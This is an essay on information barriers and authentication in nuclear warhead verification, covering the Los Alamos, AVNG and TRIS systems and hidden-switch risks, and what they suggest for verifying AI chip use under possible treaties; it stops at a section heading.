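# Authentication and information barriers in nuclear warhead verification as a model for AI chip verification

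## The problem shared by warhead inspection and data-centre inspection

In a nuclear warhead inspection, a state declares that a sealed container at a weapons plant holds a warhead. Inspectors from another state may not open the container, so they depend on a radiation detector beside it. Neither side will let the other control the detector alone, because the owner fears that a good detector would also reveal how to design a warhead, and the inspectors fear that the owner could make it report a warhead where there is none.

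Arms-control researchers have worked on instruments for this situation since the 1990s. AI governance researchers have more recently run into a similar problem. If two rival states agreed to limit how they use AI chips, each would want to check the other's data centres but would refuse to reveal what its own were computing. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no earlier close study of how lessons from nuclear verification could apply to AI.

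A few terms recur in both fields. The host is the party that owns the inspected item or data centre and wants to protect its secrets (AI papers often say "prover"). The inspector is the party that checks the host's declaration (in AI papers, often the "verifier"). An information barrier is a set of equipment and procedures that takes in secret measurements and releases only an agreed, non-secret result. Certification gives the host confidence that the equipment is safe to use and releases no secrets. Authentication gives the inspector confidence that the equipment is genuine and its result true. British work also uses "authentication" for the check on the item in the container, as *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a peer review of the British defence ministry's research, does. "Warhead confirmation" is a less confusing name for that check.

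### What a detector picks up

Plutonium and uranium are radioactive, and the walls of a container do not stop all of their radiation. When a nucleus decays, it often emits a gamma ray, a particle of high-energy light. Each isotope (a variant of an element with a particular number of neutrons) emits gamma rays at its own fixed energies. Uranium-235, the main isotope in weapons uranium, emits them at 185.7 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Plutonium-239 emits them at several energies, including some between 630 and 670 keV. A detector with a very pure germanium crystal, cooled to the temperature of liquid nitrogen, measures gamma-ray energies precisely enough to tell these apart. It produces a spectrum, a graph of how many gamma rays arrived at each energy, to which every isotope in the container adds its own peaks.

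Neutrons come from a different process, spontaneous fission, in which some heavy nuclei split and emit neutrons. In weapons plutonium the main source is plutonium-240, an impurity. Anderson and colleagues put the rate at about 60,000 neutrons a second for each kilogram of weapons-grade plutonium, and about one a second for each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium. A neutron counter therefore detects plutonium easily but is a poor tool for finding uranium. In a large lump of fissile material, one spontaneous fission can start a chain of others that lasts up to a millisecond. The neutrons then arrive in bursts, and physicists can estimate the mass of the plutonium from the pattern of the bursts.

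A full gamma spectrum reveals much more than the identity of the metal. An isotope emits its gamma rays in fixed proportions, and whatever lies between the metal and the detector absorbs more of the low-energy rays than of the high-energy ones. An analyst can therefore estimate how much material the rays crossed by comparing the heights of two peaks from the same isotope. Rays that scatter on the way lose energy and form a smooth background under the peaks, and the shape of that background gives further clues. According to Anderson and colleagues, a spectrum taken from a metre or two away yields extensive classified information on the isotopes and geometry of the fissile material, even through shielding. By moving the detector around, an analyst could also learn the composition and thickness of the other materials.

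Giving the inspector only part of the spectrum might not solve this problem. Scientists at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), the British warhead laboratory, doubted that any part was both useful and harmless to share: "If it's useful, it's too sensitive to give away."

How much information an inspection leaks depends on the access inspectors get. In July 1989 a joint Soviet–American experiment allowed scientists from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to place a germanium detector about 70 centimetres from the centre of a warhead on the Soviet cruiser *Slava*. They measured for around 20 minutes and kept the whole spectrum. They detected uranium-235 and plutonium-239, obtained information on the uranium's enrichment, and found signs of uranium-232, which meant that the uranium had been through a reactor. Anderson and colleagues think that this reading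 revealed no sensitive design information, possibly because only one was taken. This is some evidence that a rule of zero disclosure is stricter than necessary. Later British measurements on Polaris and Trident warheads are evidence against this, because they showed how feasible it is to extract classified information from a high-resolution spectrum. Even with the full spectrum from the *Slava*, some people have suggested that the object was not a warhead.

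A host can protect its secrets by keeping inspectors at a distance, and in 1967 the United States tested how this affects verification. In Field Test 34, inspection teams with different levels of access watched the dismantlement of 72 supposed weapons, 40 of them real and 32 fake. Teams with the least access correctly told real from fake less than half the time, though calling every weapon real would have been right 56 per cent of the time. Teams with the most access were right around 80 per cent of the time. The organisers also tried to cheat in 80 measurements of the plutonium and uranium that came out of the dismantlement, and the inspectors caught at most three attempts. The final report concluded that high certainty that a weapon is gone requires giving inspectors a high level of access, which it recognised conflicts with secrecy. An information barrier is an attempt to avoid this conflict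 by giving access to the measuring instrument but not to the inspectors.

### The legal duty of secrecy

Any state would hide its weapon designs for its own security. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, adds a legal duty. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states and treats its other members as non-nuclear. Article I forbids the five to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce any non-nuclear-weapon State" to make them. In Article II, the non-nuclear states promise not to acquire such weapons or to seek or receive help in making them. If an inspector from a non-nuclear state learned a design detail during a visit, both governments could arguably be in breach, even if neither intended it.

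Governments differ in how strictly they read Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On a common reading, nobody may pass on design information learned during verification. Britain goes further and holds that verification must not reveal such information to the inspector at all. Its research programme began by assuming that no such information could be released, partly to find out where the sensitive points lay, but it left open asking ministers for an exception if verification proved impossible without one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, is not a state, but it accepted in the 1990s that the reasoning behind Article I restricted what its own staff could see.

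Two nuclear-weapon states have more freedom to share classified data with each other than a nuclear-weapon state has with a non-nuclear one. According to an American study of 1996–97, Washington and Moscow would probably need an agreement to exchange some classified data, and could negotiate one. Britain and Norway could hardly do the same when they started joint work on dismantlement in 2007. Their work was the first of its kind between a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear one, according to the preface to Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo's *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*.

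No treaty has yet required inspectors to confirm that a sealed item is a warhead. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the American–Soviet and American–Russian treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, and dealt with warheads only indirectly, through agreed counting rules. The Trilateral Initiative of 1996–2002, in which the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed an information barrier for plutonium, came closest. It lost political momentum before the parties had resolved how to authenticate the equipment.

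This gap limits how much encouragement AI researchers should draw from nuclear history. Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and concludes that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI rules would be ones that states have managed before. But those systems checked missiles, civil nuclear material and test explosions. Warhead inspection is more like inspecting a chip full of secret data, and it has only been done in research and exercises. Baker's conclusion also depends on somebody first developing methods for inspecting AI chips that are secure and protect the user's data, which is what the warhead researchers were trying to achieve for their own instruments.

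### The data-centre case

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. An AI data centre is a building with thousands of these chips or more, their power supply and cooling, and a network that connects them so that many can work on one job, called a workload.

The two workloads that matter most are training and inference. In training, the chips process a huge body of data and gradually adjust the model's weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model responds to an input. In inference, the chips apply the finished weights to new inputs, for instance to answer a user's question. Weights are computer files, and anyone who copies them has the model without having paid for the training, so hosts guard them, along with the training data and methods. An inspector who walks between the racks sees the same machines whichever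 workload is running, and so learns little about what the chips are doing.

Many proposals for checking workloads use hashes. A hash is a short string of fixed length, computed from a file of any length by a public procedure. Changing even one character of the file produces a quite different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct a second file with the same string. A host can therefore use a hash to commit to data without disclosing them. For example, it could give the inspector the hash of a set of weights in January, and a trusted device could read the weights in June and confirm that they were the same. The hash alone would not show whether the chips had ever used those weights. To establish that, the inspector needs independent evidence from the data centre, and so needs an instrument there that it has reason to trust.

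The rule being checked determines what the instrument would have to report. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) works through a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China agree to declare in advance, and allow monitoring of, every training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. Baker mentions other possible rules. Developers might have to stop training a model once it reached a certain score on a test of offensive cyber skill, or get an independent auditor's approval before a high-risk run. States might also require particular safety measures in the training of models for autonomous weapons. To check Daley's rule, an inspector mainly needs to know how many chips worked on a job and for how long. To check the cyber rule, the inspector would have to test the model itself. The weapons rule would require knowing how the developer trained the model, which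 is closer to what the host most wants to hide. A training threshold also becomes less effective over time, as Daley concedes, because models can gain new abilities from extra computation at inference, without a new training run.

Even the simple threshold would be intrusive to check. Daley expects that a monitor might ask for chip inventories, the connections between chips, their rate of use, network traffic and workload details. A rival could use this information to learn how fast the other state can mobilise computing power, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Unlike with warheads, where the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires secrecy, no treaty obliges the host to protect this information, but it has strong commercial and military reasons to do so. "The engineering task here is to separate the compliance signal from the secret," Daley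 writes, and he considers it still conjecture whether anyone can do so against a determined state.

### The political position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, no public agreement between states provides for verification of how they use AI, and no treaty caps the American and Russian nuclear arsenals. New START, the last treaty that did, expired in February. On 19 November Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and made no plan for arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept limits, because it has just over 600 warheads while the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). In September the United States and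 China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to a channel for reporting incidents. Neither has any mechanism for verification or enforcement, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), and the incident channel was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but neither government has explained publicly how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes the one recent accord that calls for outside auditors, by 31 December.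 It is between the American government and companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so it gives foreign states no right to inspect.

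## How an information barrier hides a measurement

On 16 August 2000, scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory in New Mexico, measured a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon, for a delegation of Russian officials. Much of what the detectors recorded was classified, and the only result the Russians saw was a set of red and green lights. The instrument, called the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier, was originally built for a planned storage facility for Russian weapons plutonium at Mayak, in the Urals. According to Bukharin's *Russian and US technology development*, technical solutions like this became more important in the late 1990s, when it was clear that the two states were not prepared to exchange classified technical information.

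### Six tests for a piece of plutonium

The system tested attributes, which are properties that an item of the declared kind should have. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, compared this to calling something a duck because it looks, walks and quacks like one. He thought a useful attribute had to meet four conditions. It should help to separate the items that belong under an agreement from those that do not. An instrument should be able to measure it in a reasonable time. Negotiators should be able to discuss it, which they cannot do if the property's very existence is classified. And the measurement should collect as little other information as possible.

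The aim at Los Alamos was to give confidence that a piece of plutonium was an intact weapon component. The designers chose six attributes.

| Attribute | Evidence | Condition for passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plutonium is present | Several characteristic gamma-ray peaks | Peaks stand out at five standard deviations |
| Isotopes suit a weapon | Ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 | Below 0.1 |
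| Mass is large enough | Neutron bursts, combined with the isotopic ratio | Above 500 grams |
| Plutonium is old | Gamma rays that indicate the time since its last chemical purification | Older than 1 January 1997 |
| No oxide | Extra neutrons, and a gamma-ray peak at 871 keV | At least one of the two signs of oxide is missing |
| Shape is symmetrical | Neutron counts in eight banks of detectors | No bank differs from the average by more than 15 per cent |

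Classification rules and a Russian–American agreement helped determine these numbers. The United States has an unclassified definition of weapons-grade plutonium, but Russia treats its own as sensitive, so the designers chose a ratio of 0.1, which was based on neither definition. It was far from both the American weapons-grade value and the value of about 0.25 typical of plutonium from power reactors. The American government had already declassified the fact that every American pit containing plutonium has at least 500 grams of it, and the designers took the mass threshold from that. The date came from the agreement, which barred both countries from using in weapons any plutonium produced since the start of 1997.

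The oxide test was the least satisfactory. Weapon components are metal, but no radiation measurement can directly prove that plutonium of unknown shape is metallic, so the designers looked for signs of oxide instead. When alpha particles from plutonium strike oxygen, they produce extra neutrons and a gamma ray at 871 keV. Johnson explains that both signs were unreliable, because moisture and impurities change the number of extra neutrons and nitrogen can produce the same gamma ray. The designers had to set the neutron threshold by testing samples of metal and oxide. The final rule classed an item as oxide only if it showed both signs, so an oxide with a weak 871 keV peak could have passed as metal. The designers also wanted to test for gallium, which manufacturers add to plutonium metal to stabilise it, but gave up when their detectors could not identify it unambiguously even in pieces known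 to contain it.

### From the detectors to the lights

The machine had a neutron counter in the middle and a gamma-ray detector on each side. The gamma-ray detectors were labelled Pu300/600 and Pu900, after the parts of the spectrum they covered. Ten months after the demonstration, *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) specified a successor for Mayak that would measure four of the six attributes, based on the systems already demonstrated. The document gives the fullest account of what happens to a measurement inside such a machine.

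A gamma ray that stops in the germanium crystal produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. A multichannel analyser sorts the pulses into at least 8,192 energy bins, which together make up the spectrum. A small computer then looks for the plutonium peaks and calculates the isotopic ratio. For this ratio, the 2000 machine used only the energies between 630 and 670 keV. The peaks there are weak, so an accurate result takes a long time, but a narrow range would reveal less design information if something went wrong. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* generally recommends limiting measurements in this way, because data that are not recorded cannot leak.

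The neutron counter surrounds the container with tubes of helium-3 gas, which give a pulse for each neutron they capture. A circuit counts how many pulses arrive close together, and from these bursts another computer estimates the mass of plutonium-240. To get from there to the total mass, the machine needs the isotopic ratio from the gamma-ray detector. If *m* is the mass of plutonium-240, *r* is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, and one ignores the rarer isotopes, then

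total mass = *m* × (1 + 1/*r*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that the neutron counter measures 30 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio is 0.06. The total is 530 grams and the item passes. Johnson warned that the limited counting time could make the ratio wrong by about 10 per cent. If the measured ratio were 0.066 instead, the total would be about 485 grams, and a genuine item would fail. Host and inspector can avoid such errors by agreeing on a threshold far below the true mass, but a lower threshold also lets more unsuitable items through.

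The analysers pass their results to a module called the computational block, which compares each one with a stored threshold. It outputs a pass or a fail for each attribute, a signal that the measurement is complete and, if necessary, an error signal. The measurement lasts a fixed time because, if it stopped as soon as the detectors had enough counts, an observer with a watch could estimate how radioactive the item was. For similar reasons, the error light comes on only at the end and does not indicate the cause.

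A data barrier sits between the computational block and the lights. It is a simple circuit, with no software, that lets signals travel only from the block to the lights. Another data barrier protects the operator's controls. It transmits only the closing of a switch, and no signal can come back through it. The operator can only start a background measurement, a calibration, a routine check or a measurement of an item.

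Electronic equipment also gives off faint radio signals, which someone outside could record. The computers therefore sit in a shielded, earthed metal rack, and the cables are shielded too. A separate circuit, called the security watchdog, controls the power supply. It uses simple relays, with no chips or software. If somebody opens a door, interferes with the equipment or breaks the earth connection, the watchdog cuts the power to everything else. This power cut erases the secret data, because the computers keep measurements only in memory that needs power. Their programs and thresholds are in permanent memory that the machine cannot rewrite.

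The machine also has to work with items that are not secret, because the inspector needs to see it give right answers about known material. In open mode, the inspector can attach screens and look at the full spectrum and all the intermediate results. In secure mode, the inspector sees only the lights. The machine allows open mode only for containers of a special shape, which hold known unclassified samples, and treats any other container as classified. This prevents an operator from revealing a pit's measurements by forgetting to press a button.

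The security circuits are separate from the measuring circuits, and no processor receives a signal showing whether the machine is in open or secure mode. This protects the inspector as well as the host, because the host could otherwise program the computers to work correctly in open mode and always show green in secure mode. The separation helps only if the machine matches its design, which the inspector has to establish by other means.

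### How yes-or-no answers can leak a secret

Six red or green lights have only 64 possible combinations. If the item passes every test, as the host has declared it will, the inspector learns nothing about it beyond the declaration. An inspector who could choose the thresholds could learn more.

Suppose the secret mass is a whole number of units from 0 to 1,023, and the true value is 700. The inspector sets the threshold at 512 and gets a pass, so the mass is in the upper half of the range. A threshold of 768 gives a fail, which rules out the top quarter. The next thresholds are 640 (pass), 704 (fail), 672 (pass), 688 (pass), 696 (pass), 700 (pass), 702 (fail) and 701 (fail). After these ten answers, only 700 is left. Each answer halves the remaining range, so *n* answers narrow the value to 1/2ⁿ of the original range. Twenty answers would narrow it to about a millionth of the original range,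 if the instrument were that precise.

Fixing the threshold stops this search, but an inspector could still learn something from repeated measurements. Radioactive decay is random, so the measured mass varies a little each time. If the true mass is close to the threshold, the item will sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and the proportion of passes shows how close it is. For example, if the errors are normally distributed and 84 of 100 measurements pass, the true mass is about one standard deviation above the threshold. An inspector who knows the instrument's precision can convert that into grams. If all 100 pass, the inspector learns only that the true mass is well above the threshold. Host and inspector therefore have to agree in advance on the number of measurements as well as the threshold. A threshold far from the true mass is safer.

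An inspector could shift a threshold without touching the electronics. For example, placing 100 grams of plutonium beside the item would turn a 500-gram test into roughly a 400-gram test. Renegotiating the threshold every year for the same type of warhead would also amount to a search, though a slower one. The Mayak specification blocks some of these routes by requiring permanent thresholds, few switches and a written procedure for repeat measurements. But the host would also have to control what goes into the measuring chamber and count the answers it gives over the life of an agreement.

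### What the Russian delegation saw

The demonstration began with background and calibration measurements. The Americans then used open mode to measure two unclassified samples that differed from a pit in known ways. One was an asymmetrical stack of plutonium plates with a high proportion of plutonium-240, and the other was 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide. Next they switched to secure mode and measured the pit. The Russians then chose one of the two samples, the oxide, to be measured again in secure mode to see whether the answers stayed the same. After that, the Americans showed that the watchdog shut the system down when someone tried to breach the barrier. Finally, they switched everything off and invited the visitors to come closer and discuss the equipment.

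*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* reports that the scientists showed the pit had the declared weapon-grade characteristics without releasing classified information. This is good evidence that the method could work on a real weapon component, and most later demonstrations offered less. It is much weaker evidence that an inspector should have trusted the lights. The Russians had no independent knowledge of what was in the container. Their choice of the oxide for the repeat measurement made a crude trick harder, because a machine that always showed green in secure mode would have passed the oxide too, but it did not rule out a subtler trick. The day's programme also did not include a decoy made to pass all six tests.

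Outsiders can check even less, because *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* concentrates on test results from unclassified items. *Gamma Ray Measurement Information Barriers for the FMTT Demonstration System* describes the barrier as a prototype "meant only for demonstration purposes", and adds that future work had to produce components that the governments could trust enough to certify.

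Secrecy also made the machine hard to repair. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, report that this system and an earlier prototype had intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode, where the engineers could have seen what was wrong. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes. One remedy would be a private display of error codes for the host, but this extra connection would need its own data barrier to assure the inspector that the host could not use it to interfere with the result.

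### The Trilateral Initiative's system

The Los Alamos machine of August 2000 was outside the Trilateral Initiative, but many of the same people worked on both, and the machine followed the Initiative's draft specifications as far as possible. American, Russian and IAEA experts began work on the Initiative's instruments in December 1997. *Attribute Measurement Systems Prototypes and Equipment in the United States* (Langner, Landry and colleagues, 2001) reports that the information barrier in the earliest demonstration, that month, consisted entirely of software. The experts decided that they needed a sturdier barrier, and Los Alamos showed a prototype with a hardware barrier in June 1999.

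The Initiative's own instrument was the AVNG (Attribute Verification System with Neutrons and Gamma Rays). It tested only three attributes: the presence of plutonium, an isotopic ratio below 0.1, and a mass above an agreed threshold. The United States paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear-weapons institute in Sarov, built it (Smith and MacArthur, *AVNG*, 2019). The system was ready in 2009, seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended.

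The Russian engineers put the equipment in a shielded room instead of shielded boxes, and relied more on software than the Americans had. *Progress of the AVNG System* (Budnikov, Bulatov and colleagues, 2005) describes a room 3.7 metres long with two small computers, one for measuring and one for control. During a measurement, a relay physically disconnects the line between them. The measuring computer compares the results with the thresholds, deletes the data and only then reconnects the line to report the answer. Light sensors check for two grooves around the container, which mark it as unclassified, and send their signals only to the control computer. According to *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010), the control computer cannot pass any information to the measuring computer, which therefore treats every item alike.

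In June 2009 VNIIEF demonstrated the AVNG to American observers over three days, using a mass threshold of 2 kilograms. The Americans sat in a conference room outside the secure area, with a telephone, and each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's work. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators by telephone to smile and wave at the camera. They also handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in the video.

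The Russians had made four plutonium samples for the tests, with certified masses and isotopic ratios. *AVNG System Demonstration* (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, 2010) reports that the lights showed the correct result every time. The samples measured included 3.5 kilograms at a ratio of 0.07, which should pass all three tests; 1 kilogram at 0.07, which is too light; and 1 kilogram at 0.25, which is too light and has the wrong isotopes. There was also an imitation made of californium and europium, which emitted neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. However, the paper's day-by-day account mentions no measurement of the fourth sample, which weighed 2 kilograms and had a ratio of 0.10. That sample was exactly on both thresholds, so measuring it would have shown how the machine behaved when the answer was least certain.

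The AVNG demonstration showed more clearly than the one at Los Alamos that the lights responded to differences between samples. But it did not include a secret item, so the operators simulated one by filling in the grooves on an unclassified container and repeating the measurement in secure mode.

Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, concludes from the project that adversaries can design such a system together, but with a great deal of work. The experts met twice a year early on, held monthly conference calls and could email each other freely, yet he thought they should have communicated more. The project took much too long, and staff turnover delayed it further, though he attributes some of the delay to budgets and policymakers. Its task was also unusually easy, because the parties had already agreed on three attributes of one metal and assumed from the start that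 all of them needed protection. Luke is impatient with calls for research into "advanced information barriers" in general, because he thinks designers can only decide what a barrier must hide once they know the measurement and the agreement it serves.

### What "trusted" meant at Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories, which does much of the engineering for American nuclear weapons, built two portable systems, the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS), dating from 1999, and the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), from 2001. In *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, Seager (2007) explains that a "trusted" system had to have design features that protected the host's classified information, and had to give the inspector confidence, through authentication, that the results accurately reflected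 the item. The word did not mean that an inspecting state had examined the equipment and accepted it.

Under earlier missile treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. For warheads, Sandia expected the host to supply the instruments, because protecting secrets came first. Using the host's equipment made it harder to convince the inspector that the measurements were genuine, which created the need for authentication.

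Both systems contain a "trusted processor" with two computers in a welded stainless-steel case. The red computer handles the secret spectrum, and the black computer handles the keypad and display. In TRIS, a steel plate about a centimetre thick separates them, and they communicate by light through pinholes in the plate. Once the measurement starts, they can exchange only whole numbers, each of which stands for a command or a message already stored on the black side, such as a test result. The red computer therefore cannot send a spectrum in normal operation, and a single failure on either side should not release one. Someone who tampered with the programs could still hide a message in the numbers, so the inspector and the host both have a reason to examine the programs.

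TRADS tests two attributes, plutonium mass and isotopic ratio, and its designers required it to measure complete weapons as well as components. It runs on a battery and has a single germanium detector and no neutron counter. This simplicity makes its estimate of the mass poor. Plutonium absorbs many of its own gamma rays, so most of those that reach the detector come from near the surface of the metal. TRADS can estimate a minimum mass from them, but Seager notes that the threshold may have to be considerably lower than the actual mass.

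TRIS instead measures a reference item, stores the result as a template, and later checks whether other items match it. Its sodium iodide detector is cheaper than a germanium one but cannot separate gamma-ray energies as finely. TRIS reduces the whole spectrum to 17 numbers, each of them the count in a broad band of energies (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001, *Trusted Radiation Identification System*). For each band, it squares the difference between the new item and the template and divides the result by the variance, which expresses how much two genuine items are expected to differ. The average of these values, with a small statistical correction, is the reduced chi-square. An item matches if its reduced chi-square is less than 4, so the typical difference can be up to about twice the expected one.

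TRIS allows an extra difference of 1 per cent in bands dominated by plutonium-239, but 20 per cent around 662 keV, where americium-241 emits a strong gamma ray, because the amount of americium varies from one piece of plutonium to another. Suppose a template has 10,000 counts in each band and a new item differs by 600. If one ignores the background, random variation contributes 20,000 to the variance. The 1 per cent allowance adds 100², or 10,000, so the difference scores 600²/30,000, which is 12. With the 20 per cent allowance, the same difference scores only 0.09. These tolerances prevent TRIS from rejecting genuine warheads for harmless variations, but they also allow a cheat's item to differ somewhat from the template and still pass.

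### Attributes or templates

An attribute test needs no secret reference data. *Composite Signatures of Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Technologies* (Kouzes and Geelhood, 2002) defines it as comparing calculated properties with a previously agreed range. Anything within that range passes, whether or not it came from a weapon. At Los Alamos, a symmetrical 600-gram lump of old weapons-grade metal should have turned every light green. A state could hand over such lumps and keep its heavier pits. Some ordinary materials also come close to passing. Johnson's example is a planned American plant for taking pits apart, whose products would be old, weapons-grade, present in large amounts and possibly metallic. Of the attributes he considered, only shape would distinguish them from intact components.

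Raising the thresholds makes a substitute more expensive. The AVNG's 2-kilogram threshold would have rejected the 600-gram lump. But a higher threshold also reveals more about an item that passes, and a 2-kilogram threshold cannot work for weapons that contain less than that. Better detectors may not solve the problem either, since the signal depends on the shape of the metal and on whatever surrounds it. *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes* (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2017) surveys the neutron and gamma-ray methods and examines how well they can characterise an item whose configuration the inspector does not fully know.

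It is harder to make a substitute that matches a template, because the substitute has to imitate a particular object, but it is still possible. For example, a thin shell of plutonium might produce nearly the same gamma rays as a thick one, because the inner metal contributes so little to them. *Low-resolution gamma-ray spectrometry for an information barrier* notes that the developers of earlier template systems were not fully transparent about them, and that these systems may miss some relevant ways of cheating. It proposes an open design that compares three signatures instead of relying on the spectrum alone.

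The template also has to be stored between inspections. A template derived from a warhead's gamma-ray spectrum would itself be sensitive, according to *Physical Encryption of Sensitive Gamma-Ray Templates* (Hamel, 2019). Kouzes and Geelhood thought that templates had received less development than attributes partly because classified templates are difficult to store. TRIS keeps the template on a small memory device that connects only to the red computer, and adds a digital signature, a code that shows whether anyone has altered the data. To create the signing key, the red computer combines a random number from the host with one from the inspector, so neither can work out the key alone. The key disappears when the power goes off. At the next inspection, the inspector can check that the template is the same one without being able to read it. Other researchers have tried to avoid storing secrets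 at all.

A signature cannot show that the template came from a real warhead. If the host presents a fake as the reference item, every matching fake will pass and a real warhead will fail. An attribute test on the reference item would exclude the crudest fakes, but it has the weakness that led people to prefer templates. The inspector might do better to pick the reference item from a deployed missile, where the host has a strong reason to keep working warheads, and to guard it continuously until the measurement, but this would require access to deployed forces. Sandia's technicians did not face the problem of proving the reference item genuine when they developed the method for domestic use. The Pantex plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads, has used templates since 1994 to confirm the identity of pits in containers. The owner of the pits was checking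 its own stock, so it could know the reference was genuine and did not need to hide the data from itself.

Attribute systems have a milder version of the reference-item problem. Inspectors normally test an instrument on samples like the ones they will measure. Langner, Hsue and colleagues explain that inspectors cannot do so here because the best samples would come from the warhead stock, and verifying them independently would reveal the secrets. The inspectors have to use unclassified samples that may be quite unlike a weapon. Good results on those samples show that the instrument can measure plutonium, but they are weaker evidence about how it will perform on a pit of unknown shape in a heavily shielded container.

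### Later trials and successors

American and British scientists then tested whether they could build a barrier quickly from commercial parts. They built one around a commercial neutron counter for a joint exercise in 2011, then modified it and tested it extensively in a measurement campaign in 2013–14. *Fission Meter Information Barrier Attribute Measurement System* reports that it could measure an item, compare its plutonium mass with a threshold and display only the result, without an operator's help after the start command. The developers presented the system as cheap and quick to deploy. Commercial equipment had made it fairly easy to hide the number, but the developers thought that real use would probably require further technology to authenticate the system and detect tampering.

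Sandia completed a next-generation version of TRIS in 2011. *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* lists some weaknesses of the earlier design. The original's multichannel analyser, which handled the secret spectrum, was outside the protected case, and one programmable chip contained data that the software checks did not cover. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes a further redesign that puts the red and black computers in separate cases, with the detector built into the red one. The redesign also turns the circuit boards so that they show more clearly in X-ray images of the closed case. TRIS still works by template matching, as it did in 2001, and several of the changes are meant to make certification and authentication easier.

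## Why the inspector should believe the result

A green light is evidence for an inspector only if a fake item would have turned it red. With an ordinary instrument, the inspector could check the measurements, but an information barrier hides them. According to the Los Alamos paper *Information barriers and authentication* (2001), the need for authentication follows directly from what makes a barrier useful. In *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012) remark that a barrier that is very good at protecting the host's secrets is also very good at withholding from the inspector any information that could confirm the declaration.

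The inspector therefore needs some other reason to trust the machine. According to *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001), authentication has to establish that the design is correct, that the machine matches the design, that it works as designed, and that it has no hidden features that would let it pass an item that does not fit the declaration. The last is the hardest, because the inspector has to show that something is absent from a machine the host probably supplied.

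### The hidden switch

Suppose a host wants to pass off some fakes as warheads. It could build a detector that gives the right answer for every test sample but, after a certain signal, shows green whatever is in the container. Engineers often call this a "hidden switch". Kouzes and Fuller state that functional testing, which means trying the machine on known samples, cannot reveal it.

1. A test shows how the machine responds to the inputs it receives during that test.
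2. The machine can receive far more inputs than anyone could try. Suppose the trigger is a pattern of 40 short intervals, in each of which the neutron count is slightly high or slightly low. There are 2⁴⁰ such patterns, about 1.1 trillion, and trying one a minute would take about two million years.
3. The host knows the trigger and the inspector does not, so the host can choose one that is very unlikely to occur in a test by accident.
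4. During a real inspection the inspector cannot see the measurements, and so cannot notice the trigger.
5. The inspector does not know independently what is in the container, and so cannot recognise a wrong answer.

So an unrigged machine and a rigged one would produce the same test results, and the inspector could not tell them apart during an inspection either. If the inspector initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a working machine is rigged, a thousand correct answers should leave that figure unchanged, because both kinds of machine would give them. Testing is still worthwhile, because it can expose a machine that is badly designed, wrongly assembled or broken.

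An information barrier is also meant to block outside signals, which Kouzes and Fuller think makes a hidden switch harder to use. Shielding can stop a radio signal, but the detectors have to admit radiation from the container, and the host decides what goes into it. The host could trigger the switch by packing a small radioactive source with the fake. A switch that depended on the date, or on the number of measurements so far, would need no outside signal.

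The inspector could also try to slip known fakes in among the real items, so that the host would not know when to send the signal. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to think of a way to put a reference sample into the machine without the host knowing. The samples contain kilograms of plutonium or uranium, and the measurements take place in the host's own building. Even if the host did not know, the test would not expose a trigger packed inside the host's own fakes, because the inspector's samples would not contain one.

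### Who handles the machine last

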